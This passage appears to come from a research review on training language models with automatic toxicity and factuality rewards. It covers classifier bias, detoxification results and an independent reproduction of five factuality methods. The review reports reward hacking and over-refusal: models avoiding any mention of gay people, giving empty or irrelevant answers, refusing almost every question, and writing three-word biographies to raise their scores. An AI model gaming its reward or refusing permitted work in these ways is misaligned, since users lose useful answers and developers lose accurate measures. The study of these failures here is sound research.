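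Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, go further and read the score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated it on a collection in which half of the texts were toxic. Suppose that only 2% of a model's output is toxic, but that its toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in the collection. A score of 0.7 then means a probability of less than 5%:

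$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.02}{0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.98} \approx 0.045$$

This does not change the order of the scores, so a method that only compares responses to the same prompt may be unaffected. But a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 flags a larger share of harmless text as a model becomes less toxic.

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored an old set of prompts and found about half as many toxic ones. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 models on a widely used toxicity benchmark. If Perspective changes during a training run that uses its scores as the reward, the reward changes too.

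### Measuring the worst of 25 continuations

The prompts in that study came from Gehman and colleagues, who built the standard test of toxic output. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of it, Perspective scores them, and two measures summarize the results:

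- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- **Probability of toxicity** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the probability of at least one toxic continuation over repeated samples was 0.88 for toxic prompts and 0.48 for non-toxic ones. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity rate of only 2.6% per continuation would produce the second figure, so it does not mean that half of the model's output was toxic.

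Three of the researchers also labelled texts themselves. They agreed with Perspective 88% of the time on 100 documents written by people, with a Pearson correlation of 0.83, and 80% of the time on 100 texts by GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.65. Perspective was therefore already less reliable on machine-written text before anyone had trained a model to lower its scores.

### Why readers disagree

Readers can disagree about whether a text is toxic without either being mistaken, and even Jigsaw's definition is open to dispute. It requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, but the instructions for Jigsaw's annotators allow the label if either is true. The definition also assumes that toxic comments drive people away, while Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts led people to spend less time on social media.

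Whether a reply is toxic can depend on the question it answers. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that replies "Yes, this is common sense." The reply is harmless by itself, but not if the question was whether disabled people are a burden on the world. A classifier given only the reply can't distinguish the two cases.

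Toxicity ratings can also depend on the raters' backgrounds. Suppose three of ten raters find a joke insulting, and all three belong to the group it mocks. The average rating is 0.3, so a cut-off of 0.5 labels the joke non-toxic. A panel drawn only from that group might label it toxic, and neither panel would be mistaken. Hartmann and colleagues report that annotators' beliefs and demographics influence their labels in borderline cases, and that Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were.

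Other scoring errors are more obvious. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a finding that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Dialect has a similar effect. Welbl and colleagues found that 27.9% of a sample of tweets in African-American English scored above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in English associated with white speakers. This gap alone does not prove bias, because the tweets may differ in content. But earlier studies cited by Gehman and colleagues found that toxicity classifiers overrate the toxicity of text in African-American English. One reason is that the classifiers rely heavily on individual words, including swear words and slurs, whose meaning depends on who is speaking.

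### DeepMind's test of detoxified models

Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested whether lower scores meant less toxic text to human readers. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on web pages and tried three ways to make its output less toxic:

- **Filtering the training data.** They removed every document that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
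- **Filtering the output.** A separate classifier, based on the language model BERT, checked up to four continuations. The system returned the first one with a score below 0.01 or, if there was none, the one with the lowest score.
- **Steering the output.** A method called PPLM used a small toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it wrote.

The study shows how far people and Perspective agree after these methods push strongly toward low toxicity scores. None of the methods used reinforcement learning, so the study does not show what happens when a model trains on a toxicity reward.

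The human study covered 300 continuations from each version of the model. At least three of 49 annotators rated each continuation, and the researchers counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0. High toxicity scores had become rare, so they selected more high-scoring texts than the models would normally produce and corrected for this in the averages.

The raters agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for the original model's text and 0.48 overall. Raters agreed more closely than this in most of the factuality studies described earlier, but less closely on claims about specialist concepts.

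Many of the difficult cases came from gaps in the instructions, which left raters unsure how to treat neutral reports about war, quotations of toxic remarks, satire, and rudeness toward Nazis. Raters would probably agree more if a developer wrote a rule for each case, but their agreement would reflect the developer's choice of standard and wouldn't show that the standard was correct.

The next table shows Perspective's results for continuations of up to 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the length the raters saw. The last column is the Spearman correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings.

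| Version | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Steered output | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Filtered output | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Filtered training data | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Filtered data and output | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

On average, the human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so a developer could usually have used Perspective to tell correctly whether one of these methods had made the model less toxic.

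The scores were less reliable for individual texts. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic than expected from the scores, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest interventions, raters judged most of these texts non-toxic. The evidence is limited for the version that combined all three methods, which had only three samples in the top range.

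Filtering lowered the correlation, but steering raised it to 0.59 and combining all three methods returned it to the original 0.49, so there was no steady decline. The BERT classifier correlated better with human ratings than Perspective did for every version except the one with steering alone. This suggests that a different classifier could avoid some of Perspective's errors on these texts.

The cut-off described earlier explains part of the increase in false alarms. As toxic text becomes rarer, harmless texts that were scored too high make up a larger share of the texts above the cut-off. Bias also contributes. Among texts that scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% for the original model to 30.2% after the strictest filtering of the training data. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 random continuations and judged 16 to be false alarms, 17 unclear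 and 17 toxic.

These false alarms would matter more in a reward than in an evaluation. Once most high-scoring texts are harmless, a model can lower its toxicity score further by avoiding the words that trigger the classifier. Training would then discourage it from mentioning gay people at all, with little or no reduction in toxicity.

### What the filtering cost

Filtering the training data already had some of this effect. Welbl and colleagues measured it with the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. With the strictest filter, the loss rose by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be toxic. Overall, the model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Raters noticed little of this damage and found the continuations almost as grammatical and comprehensible as those from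 the unfiltered model.

The loss also rose unevenly across groups. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, but filtering increased the loss more for sentences about female actors. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in African-American English were already harder for the model to predict than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened that gap.

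A small change in loss does not rule out a serious bias. Suppose an output filter accepts texts about female actors only 1% of the time. The probability of any such text falls by at most a factor of 100, so its total loss rises by at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. For a 100-token text, that is at most 0.046 per token, even though the model has almost stopped writing about female actors.

The researchers then used tweets in the two dialects as prompts to compare the original model with the one trained on the most strictly filtered data. Perspective's figures are the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, while the human figures are average ratings of single continuations.

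| Judge and model | African-American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, original | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Perspective, filtered | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| People, original | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| People, filtered | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored text generated from prompts in African-American English as more toxic, both before and after filtering. Human raters found no clear difference between the dialects in either case. A developer who trusted Perspective might have tried to correct a problem that readers did not see, perhaps by training the model to avoid features of the dialect.

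This comparison could have missed a real gap of several points, because each human average comes from only 100 samples, with standard errors between 0.02 and 0.04. People also rated single continuations, while Perspective's measure counts the worst of 25, which magnifies small differences. The annotators' instructions did not mention dialect, and raters may misjudge some expressions without that reminder.

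The study also gives a reason to want automatic toxicity scores. When asked about their well-being, about 62% of annotators said at least once that the task affected them more negatively than similar work without toxic text.

### Training with the score as a reward

Another method that changes only the output is DExperts. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. At each step, the original model assigns a score $z$ to every possible next token, and the method changes it to

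$$z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

where $z^{+}$ comes from the harmless model, $z^{-}$ from the toxic one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A token that the toxic model favors much more than the harmless one becomes less likely.

The probability of toxicity, as measured by Perspective, fell from 0.520 to 0.128. Liu and colleagues also had people compare DExperts with four other systems, using 120 prompts and 960 comparisons, each judged by three raters. They rated the DExperts text less toxic than GPT-2's 10% more often than they rated it more toxic, and found the two equally fluent.

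The modest margin in human ratings does not show that Perspective exaggerated the improvement, because the two measures are very different. If every prompt carried the same risk, Perspective's figures of 0.520 and 0.128 would correspond to about 2.9% and 0.5% of single continuations being toxic. Raters who compare one random text from each system will usually see no text that is toxic by Perspective's standard.

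*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used Perspective's score as a reward. GPT-2 writes continuations, which are sorted by score into five equal groups. The model is then trained to reproduce all of them, each marked with a special token for its group. Next, it writes new continuations using the token for the least toxic group, these are added to the collection, and the process repeats. A KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Unlike fine-tuning on the best continuations alone, this method also teaches the model what more toxic text looks like.

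Quark lowered the probability of toxicity on the test prompts from 0.520 to 0.035. Human raters chose which of two texts was less rude or disrespectful. In the table, DAPT is GPT-2 after further training on web text with low Perspective scores, GeDi steers output with a second language model, and PPO is reinforcement learning on the same reward. The last two columns exclude comparisons in which neither text won.

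| Compared with | That system's probability of toxicity | People: Quark less toxic | People: other system less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 21% | 7% |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 12% | 12% |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 15% | 6% |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 14% | 10% |
| PPO | 0.044 | 12% | 12% |

People judged Quark's text less toxic than the original GPT-2's three times as often as the reverse. This is good evidence that training on a toxicity score can produce text that readers find less toxic.

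The comparison with human ratings is weak evidence that the Perspective score can rank the trained models. DAPT's probability of toxicity was ten times Quark's, yet people rated the two equally toxic. People also rated Quark less toxic than GeDi, although GeDi scored better than DAPT on Perspective. Lu and colleagues say people found Quark less toxic than every other system, but their table shows it tied with DAPT and PPO.

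Toxic texts may have been too rare in these pairs to show differences between the better systems. But in a second test with story prompts, people preferred Quark to all the other systems, including DAPT (16% to 10%) and PPO (15% to 8%).

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, a later paper, uses its Fine-Grained RLHF method to test whether a model learns faster from a toxicity reward after every sentence than from a single reward for the whole text. Both rewards are based on Perspective scores and optimized with PPO. The whole-text reward is 1 minus the text's score. The sentence-level reward is how much each sentence lowers the score of the text so far, so if $s_j$ is the score after $j$ sentences, sentence $j$ earns $s_{j-1} - s_j$.

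Suppose the toxicity score is 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.55 after the third. If the score starts at 0, the sentences receive rewards of −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05. These add up to −0.55, the negative of the final score, so the model has the same incentive as with a single reward at the end. This method has the advantage of placing most of the penalty on the sentence that caused it, but it also gives the third sentence a small reward merely for diluting the insult.

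| Training | Highest score among 4 texts, averaged over prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2) | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

A larger model measured perplexity, where a low value suggests fluent writing. Rewarding each sentence lowered toxicity more while leaving fluency almost unchanged. These scores use 4 texts per prompt, while Quark's use 25, so the two are not comparable. Perspective supplied both the training reward and the toxicity results, and no people rated the texts for toxicity. The experiment shows that the model learned to lower the Perspective score more efficiently, but not how much of the reduction readers would notice.

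Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models inherit Perspective's biases. Their main results do not measure how well the models still handle African-American English or text about minority groups, where filtering did the most damage in DeepMind's study. A reward could do more damage than a filter because the model can learn to avoid mentioning a group in every response.

Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. Most continuations in these experiments were too short for this to matter, but a chatbot trained on such a score would receive no penalty for an insult that came later in a long response.

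### Language models as toxicity judges

Perspective's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Replies on the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, direct users of its Perspective plugin to general language models.

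Hartmann and colleagues compare the main alternatives:

| Tool | What defines toxicity | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, an open classifier | labels from Jigsaw's public competitions | flags swearing whatever the tone or intent |
| OpenAI's moderation service | OpenAI's 13 fixed categories | the model can change behind the same name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, open models from Meta and Google | a written policy in the prompt | results depend on who writes the policy |

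The last two are language models that classify text according to written instructions, so a developer can state how to treat quotations, satire or reclaimed slurs. The developer still has to choose the rules, but other people can read them and object. These models can also take more context into account. Yi and colleagues, for example, used Llama Guard to judge a question and its answer together, which the example about disabled people requires.

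Hartmann and colleagues compared how these tools are designed but did not measure how closely they agree with people. Welbl and colleagues' figures describe Perspective in 2021, so they do not apply directly to a newer judge. But one cause of the 2021 pattern affects any judge that makes mistakes.

As training makes toxic output rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the texts a toxicity judge flags. Suppose a judge catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's output is toxic, about 9% of the flagged texts are false alarms. If training reduces toxic output to 0.5%, that share rises to 69%, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed. A more accurate judge delays this problem but does not remove it. To measure the share of false alarms, a developer needs human ratings of text from the trained model.

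Newer judges can also miss toxicity. On a set of hostile questions, automatic evaluation rated an ordinary Llama chat model safer than a model that Yi and colleagues had detoxified. They attribute this to implicit toxicity that the automatic tools did not detect. They had a reason to prefer that explanation, since the result was unfavorable to their method, but it fits the known weakness of classifiers that depend on offensive words.

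Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels for new evaluations where possible, and otherwise calibrated open models with fixed versions. They also ask researchers who use an LLM judge to publish its settings and instructions. They have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that new results can be compared with old ones. These scores cannot serve as a reward, because a model in training generates texts outside the collection.

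### How toxicity differs from factuality as a target

A factuality metric can search for evidence about a new claim, but a toxicity classifier has only the text, perhaps some context, and what it learned from earlier labels or a written policy. This makes the classifier much faster. Perspective returned a score in about a tenth of a second, while even the accelerated version of VeriScore took up to five seconds. But if a model produces a new kind of insult and the classifier misses it, no search result will reveal the mistake.

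Adding raters also helps less with toxicity than with factuality. When two people disagree about a date, one of them has usually made an error that better evidence can correct. With a joke, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how many people object, which isn't enough to decide whether a model should avoid a joke that offends 10% of all readers but most of the people it is about. A reward has to turn that disagreement into one number, and any choice of raters and cut-off favors some readers over others.

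Low toxicity is also easier to achieve without being useful than factual precision is. A model rewarded for factual precision can limit itself to a few safe claims, but they still have to be true, whereas a model rewarded only for low toxicity can respond to every question with something inoffensive and irrelevant.

In one variation of Quark, Lu and colleagues trained only on the least toxic fifth of the texts. On their validation prompts, the probability of toxicity fell from 0.035 to 0.014, partly because the model became repetitive and less fluent. The number of distinct two-word phrases, relative to the length of the text, fell from 0.79 to 0.43, and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9.

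Toxicity scores have the same weakness when the task is rewriting. In *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) asked chatbots to remove the toxicity from comments while keeping their meaning. A classifier rated almost all the results as non-toxic, but they shared very little wording with the originals. Low overlap alone does not prove that the meaning was lost, because a good paraphrase can also use new words. However, the chatbots often refused to rewrite the comment, and a polite refusal also passes a toxicity check.

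Khondaker and colleagues therefore trained a second model to compare each rewritten comment with the original and warn the user if the meaning had changed. A toxicity reward needs a similar check, such as the relevance judge in Meta's factuality reward, so that a model isn't rewarded for replacing an offensive answer with an empty one.

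## Do the reported factuality gains survive independent reproduction?

The teams that invented these training methods also measured most of the reported gains. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and Meta's online method, which the paper calls FactGRPO. They first rebuilt each method with its original models and tests, then applied all five to one model and compared the results on the same tests. None of the published results reproduced in full, and in that comparison no method clearly beat the unmodified model.

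### The KnowRL and FAITH rewards

KnowRL and FAITH train on short questions with known answers. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained reasoning models using GRPO and a reward with three terms:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{fact}}$$

The format term is +1 if the response has the required layout and −1 otherwise. The correctness term is +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The last term is the share of facts in the model's chain of thought that a knowledge base supports.

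If a model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly, an attempt earns $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ on average from the correctness term, while a refusal earns 1. Refusing therefore earns more on average whenever $p$ is below two thirds.

Ren and colleagues tested the terms separately on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions:

| Reward | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|
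| Format | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| Format and supported facts | 80.7% | 17.3% |
| Format and correctness | 60.7% | 37.3% |
| All three | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| All three, with −1 for a refusal | 78.7% | 20.3% |

Adding the factuality metric to the format term increased errors. Most of the improvement came from the correctness term, and the gain disappeared when refusals lost their bonus. Refusing instead of guessing is useful, but full KnowRL training did not increase the number of correct answers. The original model answered 78.0% of the 300 questions wrongly and refused 20.3%, so it got about five right, the same number as after full training.

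FAITH rewards a response partly according to how well the model already knows the answer. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, have the model answer each training question six times and assign the question a value:

| | All six answers mean the same | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is correct | +2 | +1 |
| None is correct | −1 | −2 |

The reward for a new response is this value, plus 1 if the response is correct. A reward model learns to predict the total, and PPO uses its predictions as the reward. The prompt also describes the model's state of knowledge in words, such as "known and honest".

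The value is the same for every new response to a given question, so a correct response always scores exactly 1 more than any other, and PPO's critic can learn to subtract the part they share. The formula has no term for refusing, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, and guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Amatya and colleagues describe FAITH as rewarding appropriate refusals, but only its evaluation measure, truthfulness, gives credit for them.

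Even in the original paper, the reward contributed little. Dong and colleagues measure precision as the share of questions answered correctly among those the model seems to know. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, precision rose from 61.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 74.3% with FAITH. Fine-tuning with the model's state of knowledge in the prompt added 10.8 points, PPO, which trains the model on the reward, added 1.5, and a final correction step using retrieved passages added 0.5.

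### Rebuilding each method in its own setup

The table compares the published results with those of Amatya and colleagues. Each row uses a different measure, so only the last two columns are comparable.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | FActScore on biographies, compared with standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate for helpfulness against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
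| FactAlign, retrained | F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | SimpleQA accuracy on attempted questions | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| Meta's method | Precision on biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH, PPO step | Precision on known questions | +1.2 | +0.3 |

When Amatya and colleagues reproduced FLAME, its advantage in accuracy was about half the published size. But training on factuality pairs did not raise the biography score, which went from 54.6 to 54.2. FLAME scored higher because standard preference training lowered the score more, from 53.9 to 51.6. The original developers had released neither code nor reward models, so Amatya and colleagues had to use substitutes, which may also have affected the helpfulness result.

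FactAlign's released model provides the best evidence of a real gain. On 190 prompts, it averaged 12.0 unsupported claims per response, down from 14.7 for its starting model, and 32.4 supported claims, up from 30.5. F1@100 rose by 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.2), and the gain persisted when Wikipedia replaced web search as the evidence. The version that Amatya and colleagues retrained did worse than its starting model, but they had left out the general preference data that FactAlign's developers had already found essential.

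KnowRL's gain reproduced only because the accuracy measure ignores refusals. Out of 500 questions, the original model attempted 449 and got nine right (2.0% of attempts), while the released KnowRL model attempted 35 and got two right (5.7%).

The refusal rate of retrained KnowRL models depended heavily on the training settings. With the paper's learning rate and an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, the model refused 0.2% of the time. Four other runs skipped the fine-tuning or used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the paper's, and all four ended with refusal rates of 97% to 100%.

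Amatya and colleagues trained with Meta's method for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number. Precision rose slightly and the number of supported claims fell, whereas Chen and colleagues at Meta had reported large gains in precision and some gain in detail.

FAITH's PPO step clearly improved precision on two of four datasets. The trained model almost never refused, as one would expect from a reward that gives nothing for refusing, even though 17% to 56% of the questions were classified as unknown.

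### Five methods on one model

For the common tests, Amatya and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 using adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model. Training changed only these weights and left the rest of the model fixed. GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The SimpleQA columns below show counts calculated from the published rates.

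| Model | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: declined | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 | 154 | 812 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 | 40.3% |
| Meta's method | 52 | 534 | 414 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 17.0% |

Meta's method gave 18 more right answers and 380 more wrong answers than the original model. FLAME made fewer errors by declining to answer more often. None of the improvements in accuracy was statistically significant.

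VeriScore evaluated biographies and answers to the factual prompts in Alpaca Fact. Some columns below count a supported claim only if an LLM also judged it relevant to the prompt.

| Model | Biographies: claims | Biographies: precision | Biographies: relevant precision | Biographies: relevant F1@20 | Alpaca Fact: relevant F1@19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 0.500 |
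| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 | 0.500 |
| Meta's method | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 | 0.012 |

FAITH has the highest precision on biographies because its biographies average three words, but its F1@20 is close to zero. Meta's method has the only other significant gain, an increase of 0.017 in relevant F1@20. When Amatya and colleagues set $K$ to 23, the median number of claims after they added another run to the comparison, this gain was no longer significant.

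Most of the changes, good or bad, happened during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training or reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning alone, the model trained with Meta's data scored 23.6% on TruthfulQA and the FAITH model scored 16.5%. The later stage changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points in any method, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the choice between online and offline training matters little. But since neither kind of training moved the scores much in these runs, the comparison is weak evidence about longer ones.

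### What each reward gave credit for

Amatya and colleagues also scored the models' answers with each of the five rewards. If training had worked as intended, each reward should have scored the model trained on it higher than the original model. FLAME's reward scored the original model higher. FactAlign's scored its own model higher, but only slightly. Meta's scored its own model much higher, because the other models never used the required layout and got −1 each time.

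Meta's reward also gives credit for true statements unrelated to the question. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and zero for relevance. This example comes from the first run, which mistakenly omitted the relevance term, but including it in a second run made no measurable difference. The relevance term adds at most 0.1, so the reward still rose with the number of irrelevant claims.

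Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. The reward does leave room for it, but the evidence that training taught the model to do it is weak. Claims that were supported but irrelevant appeared in 36% of the biographies by Meta's method, the lowest rate among the methods that wrote long answers, whose rates went as high as 46%. After training, the average number of such claims fell from 1.4 to 1.1 per biography and rose from 4.0 to 4.4 on Alpaca Fact.

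FAITH's training favors short answers. Its correctness check counts a response as correct if the reference answer contains it, so "Mary" would match "Mary Wollstonecraft". The fine-tuning examples probably matter more, since they are short reference answers. Fine-tuning on them cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, and the average stayed at 3 after PPO.

KnowRL's reward gives credit for abstention on short questions, but most of the reward stops working on long ones. The model never wrote the layout that the format term checks for, and the factuality term looks up a Wikipedia page by its title, which an open-ended prompt doesn't supply. The only working part left was an LLM's judgment of whether the answer was correct, which did nothing to discourage a long list of dubious claims.

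### Evaluation choices that moved the scores more than training

Several choices made by the evaluators had larger effects than any of the methods that still wrote full answers:

| Change in the evaluation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Count only relevant claims | precision falls 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on Alpaca Fact |
| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | precision falls about 20 points |
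| Raise $K$ from 5 to 29 | the original model's F1 on biographies falls from 0.44 to 0.33 |
| Replace GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b as judge | up to a third of TruthfulQA grades change |

The choice of $K$ mostly lowered every model's score equally, so it had little effect on comparisons between them. In an earlier scoring of the biographies, Meta's method scored 0.016 to 0.032 higher than the original model at every $K$ tried.

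The evidence source mattered more because it changed the ranking. Meta's method had slightly lower precision than the original model when claims were checked with web search, but significantly higher precision when they were checked against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported, so the higher precision may reflect a shift toward well-documented facts more than a gain in truth. Even so, the finding of no improvement depends partly on which evidence source the metric uses.

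When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. VeriScore also gives zero precision to responses with no claims, so FAITH scored only 10.1% on Alpaca Fact. It would have scored 78.1% if those responses had been left out.

### The human audit

Two of the paper's authors checked 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. They took 50 claims from each of the six models, split evenly between claims VeriScore had accepted and rejected, and also between claims the LLM had labeled relevant and irrelevant. They used only the search results to judge whether each claim was supported.

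| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore and the annotators' consensus | 84% | 0.65 |
| VeriScore and the first annotator | 80% | 0.58 |
| VeriScore and the second annotator | 75% | 0.49 |
| The two annotators | 78% | 0.50 |

VeriScore agreed with each annotator about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. Its 84% agreement with their consensus does not show that it is more reliable than a person, because the consensus excludes every claim on which they disagreed, and those are probably the hardest.

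VeriScore's errors were mostly rejections of claims that the annotators accepted. Where both annotators agreed, it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Together with the overall agreement, these figures imply that it accepted about 4 of the 57 claims that the annotators rejected, a false-positive rate of 7%, and rejected about 28 of the 146 that they accepted. If the 97% and 65% rates held for all the original model's biographies, about 17 of the 27.6 claims would be supported, instead of the 12 that VeriScore counted.

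The relevance labels were also too strict. Of the claims the LLM kept, 99% were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant, so the 4 to 15 point fall in precision overstates how much irrelevant material the answers contained.

### Why accurate labels did not produce a better model

Auditing individual claims can't reveal a fault in the formula that combines them. "Garden designers consider the soil type" is a supported claim, and a person would label it as supported, so the answer about Diego Suarez would get a high factuality score even with a perfect verifier.

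Like most validation studies, the audit also did not test whether the metric can rank several answers to the same prompt, because it took at most one claim from each response. Two answers by the same model may differ by only a few claims, and if the metric extracts a different list each time it runs, that variation can hide the difference.

Only Meta's method trained on VeriScore's labels. FLAME and FactAlign used other claim checkers. VeriScore's accuracy is irrelevant to KnowRL and FAITH because neither used VeriScore in training, and their rewards depend mainly on grading short answers.

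A simpler explanation in that case is that the model hardly learned to raise its reward. The average reward was 0.704 over the first 80 steps of the first run and 0.718 over the last 80, while individual batches varied by as much as 0.9. Because the reward stayed almost flat, this run can't show whether a higher VeriScore reward would have made the answers more accurate.

### How much the null result proves

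Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that they used one small model, trained it with adapters, and ran each method once with less training than the original papers used. Their result does not refute Meta's, because Meta updated all the model's weights over about ten times as many steps. The common test also changed an important part of FLAME. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own answers so that it would not learn to state unfamiliar facts, but in the common test Llama 3.1 learned from answers written by Llama 2.

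The reproduction is most convincing where it explains the source of an apparent gain, such as KnowRL's refusals or FAITH's three-word biographies. Longer training would not change what the measures behind those gains leave out.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about discrepancies between the papers and the released files. Only FAITH's developers had replied by the time Amatya and colleagues published their paper. They supplied the missing data for the retrieval step and confirmed that they had lost one of its configurations. None of the teams appears to have published a response yet.

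Other groups have rerun some of these methods as baselines for their own, with mixed results. The comparison in *Only Say What You Know*, described earlier, used a version of Meta's reward that included the detail and relevance terms. Dong and colleagues tried preference training modeled on FLAME. Precision on known questions was 2.9 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama 3 and 0.6 points lower on Mistral.

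Ren and colleagues retrained a reasoning model with FactTune, and its wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 76% to 43%. But its right answers also fell, from about seven in 300 to one in 300, so this gain too came from the model refusing to answer more questions. These teams, too, may have tuned rival methods less carefully than their own.

The most useful next test would be for an outside team to run Meta's method at full length and have people check the answers. Meta's published run used 40 Nvidia H100 processors, while Amatya and colleagues used two processors for their first run and three for their second.

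## How many human labels are still needed, and what for?

Training on factuality takes thousands of scored answers, but Amatya and colleagues needed only 300 labelled claims to find that VeriScore rejected many true ones. A developer can use a sample like this to measure a metric's errors, correct its average score and look for mistakes that other metrics share.

### What a label costs

Checking a biography usually costs about $4, a figure Tian and colleagues trace to Min and colleagues, who spent about $2,000 on 505 biographies. They hired freelance fact-checkers at $15 to $25 an hour after a two-hour qualification test. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), fact-checkers were paid $2 per paragraph, or about 10 cents per fact, since paragraphs averaged 21 facts. They took three to five minutes per paragraph, and pairs of them gave the same label to 74% to 85% of the facts, depending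 on which model wrote the text.

Specialist text costs more to label. In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023), three workers each assessed 150 samples for accuracy and writing quality. Samples based on a single document took 15 to 20 minutes each. The assessments cost just over $3,700 in total, or about $8 each.

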